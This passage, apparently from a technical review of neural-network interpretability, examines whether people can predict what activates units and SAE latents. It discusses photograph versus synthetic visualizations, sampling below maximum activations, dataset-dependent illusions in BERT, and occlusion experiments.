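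Within each network, people found some units far easier than others. The researchers tested whether a unit was easier to understand if its activation was concentrated in one part of the image, or if it was active on only a few images. Neither property was meaningfully related to people's scores. The result for rarely active units is relevant to SAEs, whose latents are rarely active by design.

### Photographs stay ahead

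Zimmermann and colleagues compared photographs with synthetic images in seven of the nine networks, and photographs were more helpful in all seven. They left out the other two, both vision transformers, because they knew of no justifiable method for visualizing them.

One of the seven networks was a ResNet-50 trained to resist adversarial examples. Such networks are less sensitive to fine speckle, so optimization should produce cleaner images, and several researchers had argued that this makes visualizations more useful. The results partly supported this argument. With synthetic references, people did significantly better on this network than on the ordinary ResNet-50, and better than on every other network except Inception V1, but photographs still helped far more.

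For almost all networks, people were right more often when they were confident if they had seen photographs, but with synthetic images this was true for at most two networks.

### Are photographs favoured because the queries are photographs?

The comparison may favor the condition that uses strongly activating photographs as references, because the queries are also strongly activating photographs, from the same dataset and almost the same ranks. Participants in that condition may only need to notice that two pictures look alike.

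Borowski and colleagues raise this objection themselves and give two replies. The first is that people mostly want to explain how units behave on natural inputs, so natural queries are the right test. The second is that synthetic images are supposed to isolate what a unit responds to, so they should help people predict its response to photographs. In these experiments, they helped less than photographs did.

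But photographs show a property together with other things that usually occur with it, as with the landing gear and the Boeing 737, and the queries here contain those same things. Zimmermann and colleagues give the example of a unit that responds to feathers, whose strongest photographs would probably show birds. A participant who wrongly concludes that the unit responds to birds will still correctly pick a parrot over a truck.

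The wording of the online task makes this even easier. Zimmermann and colleagues asked people which of the two central images better matched the references on the right, which people can answer without thinking about a network. The replies therefore successfully defend the result that other photographs are the better guide for predicting responses to photographs like these, but they do not establish that photographs better show which property activates the unit. Testing that requires queries that separate the property from others that usually appear with it, for example by covering part of a photograph.

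Two other factors might have put synthetic images at a disadvantage. They activate a channel about ten times as strongly as the photographs do, so Borowski and colleagues tried stopping the optimization as soon as the activations matched. The resulting images had little contrast and hardly showed anything meaningful, so matching the activations did not make the comparison fairer. The settings of the 2017 recipe were also designed for Inception V1. In the larger study, the researchers adjusted the main settings separately for each unit, and people still did better with photographs.

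### Why these scores are close to an upper bound

Borowski and colleagues wanted to know how helpful the examples could be at best, so they made the task as easy as they could. The most important choice was to take the queries from opposite ends of the ranking. A standard model of such decisions shows how much this helps. Suppose that a participant estimates each query's activation with a random error of typical size $\sigma$, and picks the query with the higher estimate. If the true activations differ by $\Delta$, the chance of a correct choice is

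$$P(\text{correct}) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\Delta}{\sigma\sqrt{2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, which rises from 0.5 towards 1 as the gap grows. Take a participant who scores 92 per cent at the widest gap. With the same understanding of the unit, that person would score about 76 per cent at half the gap and 64 per cent at a quarter of it. The error could also be larger for middling images, since the references show only the extremes.

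People could score high on the easy task with either a good or a crude understanding of the unit, although a low score would have been strong evidence that the examples are uninformative. When Zimmermann and colleagues used less extreme queries, scores dropped sharply.

*Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems* (2023) uses the share of people who pick the right query as a practical measure of how interpretable a neuron is. That share depends on the queries as well as the neuron, so scores are comparable only between experiments that chose their queries the same way.

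The bound is approximate because better references could raise the scores. Borowski and colleagues mention tuning the synthetic images to each layer, telling people where in the network a channel is, and showing photographs and synthetic images together.

### A newer visualization method

MACO, the method that keeps the strength of each wave in the image fixed, was meant to improve the references. Fel and colleagues tested it in 2023 on 174 people, randomly divided into four groups. One group saw visualizations made with the 2017 recipe, one saw MACO images, one saw MACO images with a mask that fades out the less important regions, and one saw no visualizations. The queries were two copies of the same photograph with different parts covered.

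Both MACO groups did significantly better than the group without visualizations. Their odds of a correct answer were about twice as high with the mask and about 2.5 times as high without it. The group that saw images from the 2017 recipe did not do significantly better than the group without visualizations. People found the vision transformer harder to predict than the two convolutional networks.

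In a pilot with 42 people, the covered patch in one copy often fell on the background, and people who saw no visualizations chose correctly 83 per cent of the time. Without this group, a similar score from people who saw visualizations could have been mistaken for evidence that the visualizations helped. The researchers moved the patches before running the main study.

MACO therefore improves on the older method, but the study had no group that saw strongly activating photographs, so it doesn't show whether MACO works as well as they do. It also used only units from the output layer, each of which stands for a class such as peacock or broccoli. A participant who recognizes a peacock in the visualization can simply look for the peacock, but units in the middle of a network seldom stand for something so easy to name.

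### People and SAE latents in vision models

Few studies have tested whether people can predict what activates SAE latents in vision models better than they can predict what activates neurons. Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026) observe in *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* that researchers very often judge these SAEs by their sparsity or how well they reconstruct activations, and leave out user studies.

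Some studies involve people but don't ask them to predict whether a new image will strongly activate a neuron. In *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* (2025), three annotators at a time looked at the 16 strongest images for each of two neurons and decided which set had more similar images and was more focused on one thing. The study used the majority vote to check an automatic score. The annotators' judgments show whether the top images look coherent to people.

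The largest comparison with neurons is *Choosing the right basis for interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2026), which compares them with features from dictionary learning, the family of methods that includes SAEs. Its first version, *Local vs distributed representations* (2024), reports three experiments with a pool of 560 participants. People found the dictionary features easier to interpret than neurons, most clearly in the deepest layers. Those features also contributed more to the network's decisions, so the gain in clarity did not come from choosing directions that the network hardly uses.

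Sparsity may not fully explain the advantage of dictionary features. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* reports that in AlexNet, an early image classifier, neurons were less interpretable than principal components, the directions along which a layer's activations vary most. The method for finding principal components does not favor rarely active ones, so part of the advantage could come from looking at combinations of neurons instead of single ones.

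Chiaburu and colleagues ran a much smaller study in which people both named latents and predicted their activation. Participants looked at five strongly activating images for each of two latents and wrote down the concept. They then estimated, on a scale from 0 to 2, how active the latent would be in each patch of some new images. Most people named the concepts "branches" and "water", as did a language model working from written captions.

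Their predictions were much less impressive. The correlation between predicted and actual activations averaged 0.51 for branches and 0.63 for water, and varied considerably between people. A correlation of 0.51 accounts for only about a quarter of the variation in activation. Six of the 20 test images did not activate the latent anywhere, and only 7 of the 16 participants recognized all or nearly all of these. Those seven had written more detailed descriptions than the others. The numbers are imprecise because there were just two latents and so few people. Still, they show that people can agree on a sensible name for a latent and remain unsure where it applies. Asking them to choose between two extreme photographs would probably not have revealed this difficulty.

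### Which models people have tested

The best-known results are several years old. Borowski and colleagues used a network from 2014, and the newest network design in the study by Zimmermann and colleagues dates from 2022. Such experiments are rare partly because they are expensive. Testing all of the roughly 7,000 units in Inception V1 would take more than 200,000 responses and about $25,000, so *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans* (2024) replaces the participants with a program.

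Colin, Oliver and Serre (2026) nevertheless tested some newer models in *Can Human Perceptual Similarity Alignment Improve Interpretability in Visual Representations?* They gave participants a visualization of an SAE feature and maps of the important regions, then asked them to predict where the feature would be active in a new image. Across a range of vision transformers, participants had more trouble with features from self-supervised models, which learn from images without labels, and from general-purpose foundation models than with features from models trained on labelled images. Much recent progress in computer vision has come from self-supervised and foundation models, so this fits the earlier finding that better models are not automatically easier to interpret.

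Training a vision model to match people's judgements of which images are similar can apparently make it more interpretable. *Does human-alignment benefit interpretability?* compares DINOv2, a self-supervised vision transformer, with its successor DINOv3 and with a version of DINOv2 adjusted in this way. The adjusted version was significantly more interpretable than either of the others.

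## What happens below the maximum and on other datasets

In the experiments so far, people mostly judged images from the two ends of the ranking, but most of the inputs that activate a unit lie in between. A researcher who names a unit from its top examples assumes that the inputs further down resemble them, which the ranking doesn't guarantee.

### What a list of top examples leaves open

Suppose a researcher runs a million images through a network and records the output of one unit. It is 10 on 100 images of dog faces, 3 on 20,000 images of curved fur, and 0 on everything else. The top fifty examples are all dog faces, so the researcher calls it a dog-face unit.

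But the unit is active on 20,100 images, and dog faces make up only 0.5 per cent of them. Giving more weight to stronger responses hardly helps, because dog faces account for only this share of the total activation:

$$\frac{100\times 10}{100\times 10 \;+\; 20{,}000\times 3} \;=\; \frac{1{,}000}{61{,}000} \;\approx\; 1.6\%$$

This problem applies to any feature. Let $x_{(k)}$ be the input with the $k$th highest activation under $f$. Any function $g$ that equals $f$ on the top $k$ inputs and is below $f(x_{(k)})$ on all the others has the same list of top examples. With nine examples from a million images, the list gives nine activations and an upper limit for the other 999,991.

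A related theorem by Geirhos and colleagues concerns the highest and lowest activations over all possible images. With a dataset, it is easier to find out what the top examples leave out, because the researcher has already recorded the other activations and only needs to look at more of the images.

Whether "dog faces" is a bad name depends partly on what the two groups have in common, and the same activations fit two explanations. Dog faces usually have fur, so the unit might respond to curved fur in general, which happens to appear mostly on dogs' faces. In that case the name is too narrow. Or the unit might have two separate responses, and the name covers only the rarer one.

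How much the fur matters also depends on what later layers do with the unit's activation. If values below 5 have no effect on those layers, the unit's response to fur doesn't change the model's output. If the effect is proportional to the activation, an image of fur has three tenths of the effect of a dog face, but images of fur are 200 times as common.

### Queries from further down the ranking

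Zimmermann and colleagues tested how far people's understanding of a unit extends below its maximum activation. They repeated their experiment with less extreme query images on two networks, the ordinary ResNet-50 and the version trained first on 400 million samples. The strongly activating query came from the 99th, 95th or 85th percentile of the unit's activations, and the weakly activating query also came from nearer the middle. The reference images stayed the same.

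The first of these steps goes a long way down the ranking, though they describe it as slight. The original queries were within the top 200 of roughly a million photographs, while the 99th percentile is around rank 10,000 and the 85th around rank 150,000. For the imaginary dog-face unit, a query at the 99th percentile would be a picture of curved fur, and the participant would have nine dog faces to judge it by.

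With photographs as references, people did much worse at the 99th percentile than on the original task, and worse still at lower percentiles. With synthetic references, which the researchers tested only on the ordinary ResNet-50, people performed close to chance. According to the text and caption, this result is for the smallest step below the maximum, but the figure's legend labels the condition "hard", which elsewhere means the 95th percentile. Zimmermann and colleagues conclude that people's understanding of a unit's overall behaviour is relatively limited.

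Part of the drop would occur even if the middling images showed exactly what the top ones show, because the two queries are now closer together in activation. Under the previous section's model of noisy judgements, if activations follow a bell curve, a person who scores 80 per cent on the original queries would score roughly 71, 65 and 60 per cent at the three harder levels with the same understanding of the unit. The scores would fall faster if the activations had a longer tail than a bell curve.

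A sharp drop could therefore mean either that units respond to something different at lower activations or that people have the right property in mind but judge its strength too coarsely. In both cases, people are less able to predict how a unit responds to ordinary images.

The results for single units are harder to explain by coarse judgement alone. Scores fell for almost every unit, but the size of the drop was not strongly related to how well people had done on the easy task. Some units that looked very clear from their top examples became hard to predict, while others remained predictable. Some of this variation is noise, because each score is based on only thirty responses and has an error of roughly seven to nine percentage points. The researchers also mistakenly kept only 63 of the 80 units the same across difficulty levels, but the overall decline looks similar for those 63. A researcher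 who uses the easy task to select clear units can't assume that they will be clear over the rest of the range.

### Do the weaker activations belong to another response?

Zimmermann and colleagues considered whether the harder task might be unfair. A unit's activations might form one large peak for most images and a small, separate peak for the strongest. If the two peaks reflected different kinds of behaviour, the references would illustrate one kind and the queries the other, so people could not reasonably be expected to connect them. They plotted the activations of 15 randomly chosen units, and each had a single peak that tapered off smoothly. They therefore expect the harder queries to reflect the same kind of behaviour as the easy ones.

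This is fairly weak evidence. The 15 units came from Inception V1, whereas the harder queries concerned the two ResNets. A single peak can also come from two kinds of response. Two equally common groups of images with bell-shaped activations of the same spread produce only one peak when their averages are no more than two standard deviations apart. A rare group is even easier to miss, since nobody would see a hundred dog faces spread over a few bars at the far right of a plot of a million images.

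This objection does little to support naming units from their top examples. If images that activate a unit moderately do belong to a separate response, the task is unfair to the participants, but someone looking at the top examples would also learn nothing about that response.

Another possible explanation is that participants may understand the unit but overlook a small patch of the property that fills the top examples. Such a patch can produce a middling activation because the activation is an average over the whole image.

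### Picking out the odd text

The closest equivalent for SAE latents uses text. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, trained SAEs on four layers of SmolLM2, a small language model with 135 million parameters. For each latent, they divided the activating texts into ten equal groups, or deciles, by how strongly the texts activate it. Each trial shows a judge five excerpts of 32 tokens each. Four come from the same decile, and the fifth, the intruder, activates other latents but not this one. They highlighted the activating tokens in the four and an equal number of random tokens in the intruder. The judge has to pick the intruder, so random guessing would be right 20 per cent of the time.

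People were right 65 per cent of the time across 56 latents and 78 per cent of the time in the highest deciles. Corrected for guessing as in the previous section, these scores correspond to knowing the answer about 56 and 73 per cent of the time.

A third of the latents scored above 80 per cent, while one in seven scored below 30 per cent, close to guessing. Paulo and Belrose judged the trials themselves. They didn't know which decile a trial came from, but they had far more experience with latents than most people who might use the results. On a smaller set of 40 latents, two human judges' scores correlated at 0.87, although each latent had only three to five trials.

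Even in the lowest deciles, accuracy remained significantly above chance. This result is more encouraging than the one for the harder photographs, but the two experiments measure different things. Zimmermann and colleagues tested whether people can use the top examples to recognize examples from the middle of the range. In the intruder task, all four activating texts come from the same part of the range, so a judge only has to notice what those four share. A judge could therefore get a perfect score on a latent that responded to recipes at high activations and to legal contracts at low ones.

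The highest decile is also much broader than a list of top examples. For the dog-face unit, it would contain 2,010 images, of which 1,910 would show curved fur.

To test whether a latent's meaning changes with its activation, Paulo and Belrose changed the intruder task so that all five texts activated the latent, but one came from a different activation decile. They gave this version to a language model, Llama 3.1 70b, and not to people. If a latent responded only to whether a property was present, texts from different deciles would look alike and the model would have to guess. If it responded to the degree of the property, distant deciles would be easier to tell apart than neighbouring ones, whichever decile supplied the intruder.

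Neither description fit well. When four texts came from the highest decile and the intruder from the lowest, the model identified the intruder 51 per cent of the time. When most of the texts were weak, it essentially never beat chance, and it identified a strong intruder among weak texts only about 13 per cent of the time. Paulo and Belrose rule out the idea that most of these latents have one meaning and are simply on or off.

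The result may mean that strong examples are similar enough for a weak one to stand out, while weak examples vary so much that any of them can look like the intruder. That would fit a latent with a clear meaning at high activations and a looser one at lower activations. It would also explain why a name based on the strongest examples seems convincing until someone looks at weaker ones. But the result depends on a language model's judgement, and people might notice differences that the model missed.

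### From the Golden Gate Bridge to other landmarks

SAE developers have also looked for that surrounding region by grading texts across the activation range. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs with up to 34 million latents on Claude 3 Sonnet, then one of Anthropic's commercial models. They chose four latents with straightforward interpretations, the best known being one that responds to the Golden Gate Bridge. For each latent, they collected roughly 1,000 activations and had a larger model, Claude 3 Opus, grade how well the text fitted the latent's proposed name, from 0 for an irrelevant text to 3 for one the name clearly describes.

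Texts that strongly activated a latent fitted its name very well, and the fit got worse as the activation weakened. The Golden Gate latent's strongest activations are nearly all on references to the bridge, while its weaker ones include references to similar bridges, other monuments and nearby tourist attractions. A latent for transport infrastructure activates weakly on mechanical instructions about which through-holes to use for particular parts.

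An SAE that Anthropic had trained earlier on a much smaller model shows the same pattern. One of its latents responds to Arabic script. Where its activation was above 5, 98 per cent of the tokens were Arabic. Where it was barely active, only 25 per cent were, so the name fits the weak activations badly. Still, Arabic makes up just 0.13 per cent of that model's training text, so a token that barely activated the latent was nearly 200 times as likely as usual to be Arabic.

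Templeton and colleagues offer several explanations for the decline:

- The model may use the strength of the activation to represent how confident it is that the concept is present.
- The latent may respond most strongly to central examples of a concept and weakly to related ideas.
- The SAE may have separated the concepts imperfectly, or the model's own directions may interfere with one another.
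- The name may be slightly wrong, in a way that shows only when the activation is low.

Only the last explanation would mean that the researchers should change the name. Grading examples against a fixed name can show that the fit declines, but not which of these explanations is right.

Templeton and colleagues are not very worried about weak activations. They expect the faintest ones to mean little, and they found that rounding small values down to zero can make latents more specific without making the SAE's reconstruction much worse. They also note that the largest activations affect the model's behaviour most.

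A critique on the forum LessWrong, *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, uses the same grades to argue that the Golden Gate name is misleading. By Claude's grades, the median text that activates the latent is irrelevant to the bridge. The name fits only at very high activations, which make up less than a tenth of the total, according to the critique's by-eye estimate from the published graph. The critique accepts that the name is good enough for changing how the model talks by forcing the latent to a high value, as Anthropic did. The mismatch is more worrying for someone who wants to use a latent as an alarm. If the alarm goes off whenever a latent named "code error" is active, it will go off for many texts without code errors. A higher threshold removes those false alarms but misses some real errors.

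A commenter on the critique agrees that researchers shouldn't name latents from their maxima alone, but objects to counting all activations equally. Removing small activations harms a model's predictions less than removing large ones, so the commenter suggests dividing the latent's total activation on texts about the bridge by its total activation on all texts. This is a better measure than a simple count if effects grow in proportion to activation, but the weighted share can still be too low to justify the name. For the dog-face unit, weighting by activation raised the share of dog faces only from 0.5 to 1.6 per cent.

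The reply also gives a reason to care about weak activations. A concept could be spread over the weak activations of several latents and affect the model only when they occur together. Someone who hides all weak activations, or rounds them to zero, would miss it.

### One neuron and three meanings

A unit's top examples also depend on the dataset, because inputs that activate it moderately in one dataset can be the strongest in another. In a collection of photographs without dogs, the dog-face unit's nine top examples would all be pictures of curved fur, and a researcher would give it another name with equal confidence.

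Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, came across this problem while trying to interpret BERT, a language model from 2018. They studied the 768 numbers that the final layer produces for a special token at the start of each sentence, and called each number a neuron. Researchers commonly treat these numbers as a summary of the sentence. In a dataset of questions from the website Quora, the top sentences for neuron 221 asked about the meaning of songs. In passages from Wikipedia, the same neuron's top sentences described events and began with a date. In sentences from novels, they described characters handling objects, such as taking a walkie-talkie out of a coat. Anyone who had looked at only one of these datasets would have found a clear meaning for the neuron.

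To see how common this is, they used four collections:

| Collection | Kind of text | Sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Quora Question Pairs | questions from a website | 164,246 |
| QNLI | passages from Wikipedia, for question answering | 58,645 |
| Wikipedia | a random subset of the encyclopedia | 203,736 |
| Toronto BookCorpus | online novels | 198,085 |

Two annotators looked at each set of ten sentences and noted any property they shared, such as a topic, a phrase or their length. Each set contained the top-activating sentences for a neuron, the top-activating sentences for a random direction (an arbitrary weighted combination of all 768 neurons), or random sentences. The annotators knew which collection the sentences came from but not whether they were top-activating or random.

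Both annotators found a pattern in 80 per cent of the 25 sets for neurons, but in only 14 per cent of the 29 random sets, so the patterns were mostly real properties of the sentences. But each neuron had an average of 2.5 distinct patterns across the four collections. The annotators also found patterns about as often for random directions, which nobody had designed or trained to mean anything (82 per cent of 33 sets). Coherent top examples are therefore weak evidence that a unit has a special role in the network.

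These numbers are small, since the 25 sets for neurons are spread over four collections. The study also covers only one model and mainly its last layer, although an informal look at two earlier layers suggested the same problem.

### How the dataset produces the pattern

Bolukbasi and colleagues trace the illusion to three causes. One is that each collection occupies its own region of the space of activations. A simple classifier could tell with high accuracy which collection a sentence came from. It is easy to see why this matters. Write the vector for a sentence as the average $m_D$ of its collection plus the sentence's own deviation $\delta$. Its activation along a direction $v$ is then

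$$\langle m_D + \delta,\; v\rangle \;=\; \langle m_D, v\rangle \;+\; \langle \delta, v\rangle$$

The first term is the same for every sentence in the collection, so only the second affects the ranking. The top ten sentences therefore depend on how that collection varies along $v$. Quora questions and sentences from novels vary in different ways, so the top sentences from the two collections can have nothing in common.

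When a neuron seems to have a second meaning on another dataset, that meaning often comes from activations below the maximum. The researchers compared a neuron's top ten activations from two collections of sentences and found that the ranges overlapped in 38 per cent of cases. In the other cases, every top sentence from one collection activated the neuron more strongly than every top sentence from the other, so the second meaning came from lower in the neuron's range. Where the ranges overlapped, different kinds of sentence could activate the neuron about equally strongly, and no threshold would have separated them.

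Different regions explain why the patterns differ. Bolukbasi and colleagues think that people see patterns in the first place because they often pick up on local clusters. BERT places similar sentences close together, so ten sentences from the edge of a collection may be neighbours that share a topic, even if no topic becomes more common along the direction as a whole. To test this, they compared how similar the top sentences are to one another with how similar each is to its nearest neighbours in the full space. The overlap between the two was larger for directions in which annotators had found a pattern, at 0.026 against 0.010 for the other directions. This supports some role for clusters, but both values are low on a scale that goes up to 1, so their conclusion that the patterns arise primarily from local clustering is less secure.

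Unusual sentences add to the illusion. The 1 per cent of Quora sentences that lie furthest from the others fill 48 per cent of the places in the neurons' top-ten lists. One question about a rap lyric is in the top ten for 56 neurons. But the illusion remained when the researchers removed this 1 per cent, and even when they removed the most distant 10 per cent.

The third cause is that annotators sometimes saw patterns that were not there. They disagreed about 38 per cent of the random sets, and one annotator reported nearly three times as many patterns per set as another.

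BERT does have some stable directions, since some of its neurons track a property in all four collections. Bolukbasi and colleagues also sorted the sentences in each collection into five groups by activation and counted common tokens in each group. Within a single collection, the token became steadily more or less common from the weakest group to the strongest in 23 to 30 per cent of neuron-token pairs, compared with 1.7 per cent expected by chance. Only 1.9 per cent of pairs showed such a trend in all four collections, but that is still far more than chance would produce in four collections at once. The researchers found these neurons by using the whole range of activations and several datasets, and they doubt that anyone could easily have identified them from top sentences.

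### Sampling the whole range

A simple remedy is to include weaker examples when naming a unit, but researchers must still decide how many to take from each part of the range. Golimblevskaia, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Insights*, divide a unit's activations into 20 bins and draw 100 examples. An example from a bin with $n_b$ members gets the weight

$$w = \frac{1}{n_b^{\,0.9}}$$

and its chance of selection is proportional to this weight. With an exponent of 0, every example would be equally likely, and with an exponent of 1, every bin would be. At 0.9, rare strong activations appear much more often than in a random sample, but crowded bins still contribute somewhat more.

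The dog-face unit shows how much the choice matters. Here is what a researcher would see in a sample of 100 active images:

| Way of choosing the images | Dog faces | Curved fur |
|---|---|---|
| The 100 strongest | 100 | 0 |
| At random | usually 0 or 1 | 99 or 100 |
| Equal numbers from each occupied bin | 50 | 50 |
| Weights with an exponent of 0.9 | about 33 | about 67 |

A researcher who saw a random sample would usually name the unit "curved fur" and miss its strongest response. The last two methods show both groups, but a researcher who sees only the images would greatly overestimate how common dog faces are. The LessWrong critique criticizes Anthropic's displays for this, since they show samples from evenly spaced intervals of activation, and calls for reporting the share of activations in each interval. With those shares, a reader can see what the unit responds to and how often.

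Researchers can also describe each part of the activation range separately. "Dog faces at around 10, curved fur at around 3" is longer than "dog faces", but it lets someone predict the unit's activation on nearly all the images that activate it. For the Golden Gate latent, this would mean stating the activation above which the name applies and describing weaker activations separately. Describing ranges doesn't help when unrelated inputs produce the same activation, as happened with some of BERT's neurons. *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* (2025) takes a more general approach, allowing several descriptions per unit, whereas most automatic methods assume that a neuron encodes a single concept.

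### Grouping examples by what caused them

If a unit needs several descriptions, someone has to decide which examples belong together. Grouping them by topic can fail, because two texts on the same topic may activate a unit for different reasons. Golimblevskaia and colleagues instead group examples by the path the activation took through the model. Their units are latents of a *transcoder*, an auxiliary network that resembles an SAE but imitates a layer's multilayer perceptron instead of reconstructing activations. This design makes it easier to calculate how much each earlier part of the model contributed to a latent.

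1. For each sampled text, list the earlier latents and attention heads that contributed strongly to the activation. (Attention heads are the parts of a language model that carry information from one token to another.)
2. Discard contributors that appear in only a few of the texts.
3. Compare every pair of texts $A$ and $B$ by the share of contributors they have in common:

$$J(A,B) = \frac{|S_A \cap S_B|}{|S_A \cup S_B|}$$

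4. Group texts with similar contributors.
5. Have a language model describe each group from the tokens that mattered, then merge the descriptions into one for the whole latent.

In Gemma-2-2B, an open language model from Google, the number of groups per latent depended strongly on the layer. It averaged 1.05 in the first layer, where latents mostly respond to particular tokens, then 4.5 in layer 7, 2.8 in layer 12 and just under 3 in layer 21.

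These are not counts of meanings, since a model can detect one property by several routes. One latent in layer 12 had several groups of texts. The texts within each group had something in common, but the groups had no clear link to each other. When the researchers hid every token that had not contributed, they saw that the latent responds to things the text has already mentioned or marks with words such as "the", "this" or "former". The groups were parts of a single, more abstract pattern. Golimblevskaia and colleagues acknowledge that their settings can divide examples too finely.

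Their evaluation also doesn't settle whether sampling the whole range gives better descriptions. With full-range sampling from a corpus of 24 million tokens, their descriptions were competitive with those that other methods derived from much larger corpora. But their method scored best when they used only top examples from a corpus of 2.3 billion tokens. The two versions differ in both sampling and corpus size, so the larger corpus may have made up for what the top examples left out. A fair test would draw both kinds of sample from the same corpus and compare how well the resulting descriptions predict the latent's activation on new texts from every part of its range.

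## Can people predict the effect of a change?

A dog's eye usually appears on a dog's face. If a unit's top-activating photographs all show both, a researcher can't tell whether the unit responds to the eye, the face or both together. More photographs from the top of the ranking don't help, because they also show both. The researcher has to change one and leave the other alone. People who know what activates the unit should be able to predict how the change affects its activation.

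### Properties that appear together

Let $e$ be 1 if an image shows a dog's eye and 0 if it doesn't, let $s$ be the same for the rest of the dog's face, and suppose that a unit's activation is

$$f = \alpha e + \beta s$$

If the eye and the face always appear together, then $e = s$ and $f = (\alpha+\beta)\,e$. The photographs determine the sum $\alpha+\beta$ but not $\alpha$ and $\beta$ separately, a problem statisticians call confounding. A unit with $\alpha = 10$ and $\beta = 0$ responds only to eyes, and one with $\alpha = 0$ and $\beta = 10$ only to faces, but they have the same activation on every photograph. Covering the eye lowers the first unit's activation by 10 and leaves the second's unchanged.

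Ferrando, Lopez-Cuena and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering*, found that confounding can produce wrong names for SAE latents in two models that answer questions about images. They had each model describe its own latents in two ways. In one, the model was given the five photographs that activated the latent most. In the other, it was given a blank white image while the researchers added the latent's direction to the activations of its vision network, and it described what it "saw". For one latent, the model described a bird perched on a branch when given the photographs, and thin, tangled branches with dark berries when given the blank image.

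The researchers then inspected the 300 latents on which the two methods' scores differed most. In one of the models, InternVL3, the photographs led the describer to name an animal instead of the background for 125 of these latents when a heatmap marked the active regions, but for only 19 when the researchers hid everything outside those regions. The researchers chose these latents for their extreme differences, and the describer was a language model, so the figures don't show how often people make this mistake. But they suggest that hiding the rest of the picture prevents it much better than a heatmap does.

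The blank-image method did worse than methods using photographs when Ferrando and colleagues tested the descriptions. They generated new images from each description and checked how often such an image activated the latent more than a random photograph did. For InternVL3, this happened about 66 per cent of the time with descriptions from the blank image, 78 per cent with descriptions from photographs with heatmaps, and 83 per cent when the model had both the photographs and the added direction.

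In the matching experiments, participants who mistook a feather unit for a bird unit would still have picked the parrot over the truck. If both query images show the same parrot, with the wing covered in one and the head covered in the other, participants have to know which part activates the unit.

### Covering part of a photograph

In *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) tested whether people can predict how a change to an image affects a channel's activation. They took a photograph that very strongly activates a channel of Inception V1 and made two copies. In each copy, they covered a square of 90 by 90 pixels, about a sixth of the picture, with the average colour of the pixels underneath. A program tried every position for the square, then used the one that left the activation highest for one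 copy and the one that left it lowest for the other. Participants saw the original photograph and both copies, and picked the copy they thought a machine would "favor" more.

The experiment used 18 channels, two from each of nine layers, with ten sets of images per channel. It involved 323 crowd workers and two experts, who were the study's first two authors. Each worker saw one of five kinds of reference:

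- nine synthetic images, made with Olah and colleagues' 2017 method
- nine strongly activating photographs
- five photographs and four synthetic images
- nine photographs with everything blurred except the most important square
- no references at all

Proponents of optimization argue that it isolates what causes a unit's activation. If so, this task should have given the synthetic images their best chance to help. The blurred photographs were an alternative way to remove irrelevant content, since they showed participants directly which region mattered.

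Without references, the workers were right 60 per cent of the time. With synthetic images, they were right 68 per cent of the time according to the abstract, or 67 per cent according to the body of the paper. With the three alternatives, they were right 66 to 67 per cent of the time. Only the condition without references differed significantly from the others, so references helped, but the kind hardly mattered. Using the earlier conversion from scores to knowledge, references raised the share of trials on which people knew the answer from about 20 per cent to about 34 per cent.

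The same researchers had also repeated the original matching task online, with 130 workers for each kind of reference. The task used nine of the 18 channels in the covering experiment.

| Online task | Photographs as references | Synthetic images as references |
|---|---|---|
| Choose between two different photographs | 84% | 65% |
| Choose between two covered copies of one photograph | 66–67% | 67–68% |

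Photographs had a lead of 19 points in the matching task but none in the covering task. Much of that lead may have come from scenery and objects that accompany the property without activating the unit. Alternatively, the covering task may be so hard that no reference could help much, an explanation that the results for experts make plausible.

### What people could work out without the references

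Carelessness among the crowd workers explains little of the low accuracy. The two experts scored only 1 to 6 per cent better, even though they had designed the task and saw the same pictures many times as they went through all ten image sets under every condition. The workers had also passed five checks on attention and effort, and they took longer when they had references to look at.

Simple rules that ignore the references did nearly as well as people who used them. Picking the copy in which the photograph's main object is more visible was right 63 per cent of the time, based on main objects that three of the researchers labelled by hand. Picking the copy whose square covers the plainer region, such as blue sky, was also right 63 per cent of the time. People who used the references therefore scored about four or five percentage points higher than someone would by assuming that networks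 respond to objects, without ever seeing the unit's examples.

Even 63 per cent may understate the object rule's accuracy. In about a third of the 180 sets of images, the three labellers disagreed on the main object or were unsure of it, and the researchers counted their answers for those sets as guesses. Using the labellers' majority vote instead of averaging their scores raises the rule's accuracy to 70 per cent, higher than the average for any group of workers. But a vote of three has an advantage over one person, so 63 per cent is the fairer figure to compare with the workers' averages.

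Zimmermann and colleagues also checked whether people made the same choices as one another. They used Cohen's kappa, which compares the observed agreement $p_o$ with the agreement $p_e$ expected by chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

The highest values were about 0.40. With two equally likely answers, that means two people choose the same copy about 70 per cent of the time. The participants' choices agreed most with a program that predicts where people look in a picture, so they may have relied on whatever caught their eye. People who saw synthetic images agreed relatively little with one another, though they were right as often as the other groups.

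Accuracy varied more between units than between kinds of reference. People did well on one unit in a late layer that apparently responded to yellow and black, which they could see in both the references and the queries. On most units they scored close to chance or a little above it. On one unit in an early layer they scored clearly below chance, which suggests that the references or the picture itself led them to the wrong part.

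The difference in activation between the two copies, relative to the original photograph, also varied from pair to pair. In some pairs it was small even though the program had chosen the best available positions for the squares. People tended to do better when the difference was large. If a unit responds to a texture that fills the whole picture, covering a sixth of the picture barely changes the unit's activation, so even someone who understood the unit perfectly would have little basis for choosing between the copies.

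A fixed square also can't cover a dog's eye without covering much of the face around it, so the experiment can't fully separate the two properties that motivated it. Images with a grey-brown square are also unlike the network's usual inputs. The researchers checked for this by comparing the network's five most likely labels before and after covering, and found agreement for 97.8 per cent of images. That shows the pictures remained recognizable to the network as a whole, but an individual channel could still respond to the square's edges.

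The experiment covers one network and one method of synthesizing images. The newer images made by Fel and colleagues did help people in a similar task, which used units that stand for whole classes.

### Changing a latent and redrawing the image

Gu, Beattie and colleagues (2026), in *From Activation to Intervention*, change the activation of an SAE latent, whereas covering a photograph changes only the input. They then turn the altered activations back into a picture and use the difference between pictures to explain the latent.

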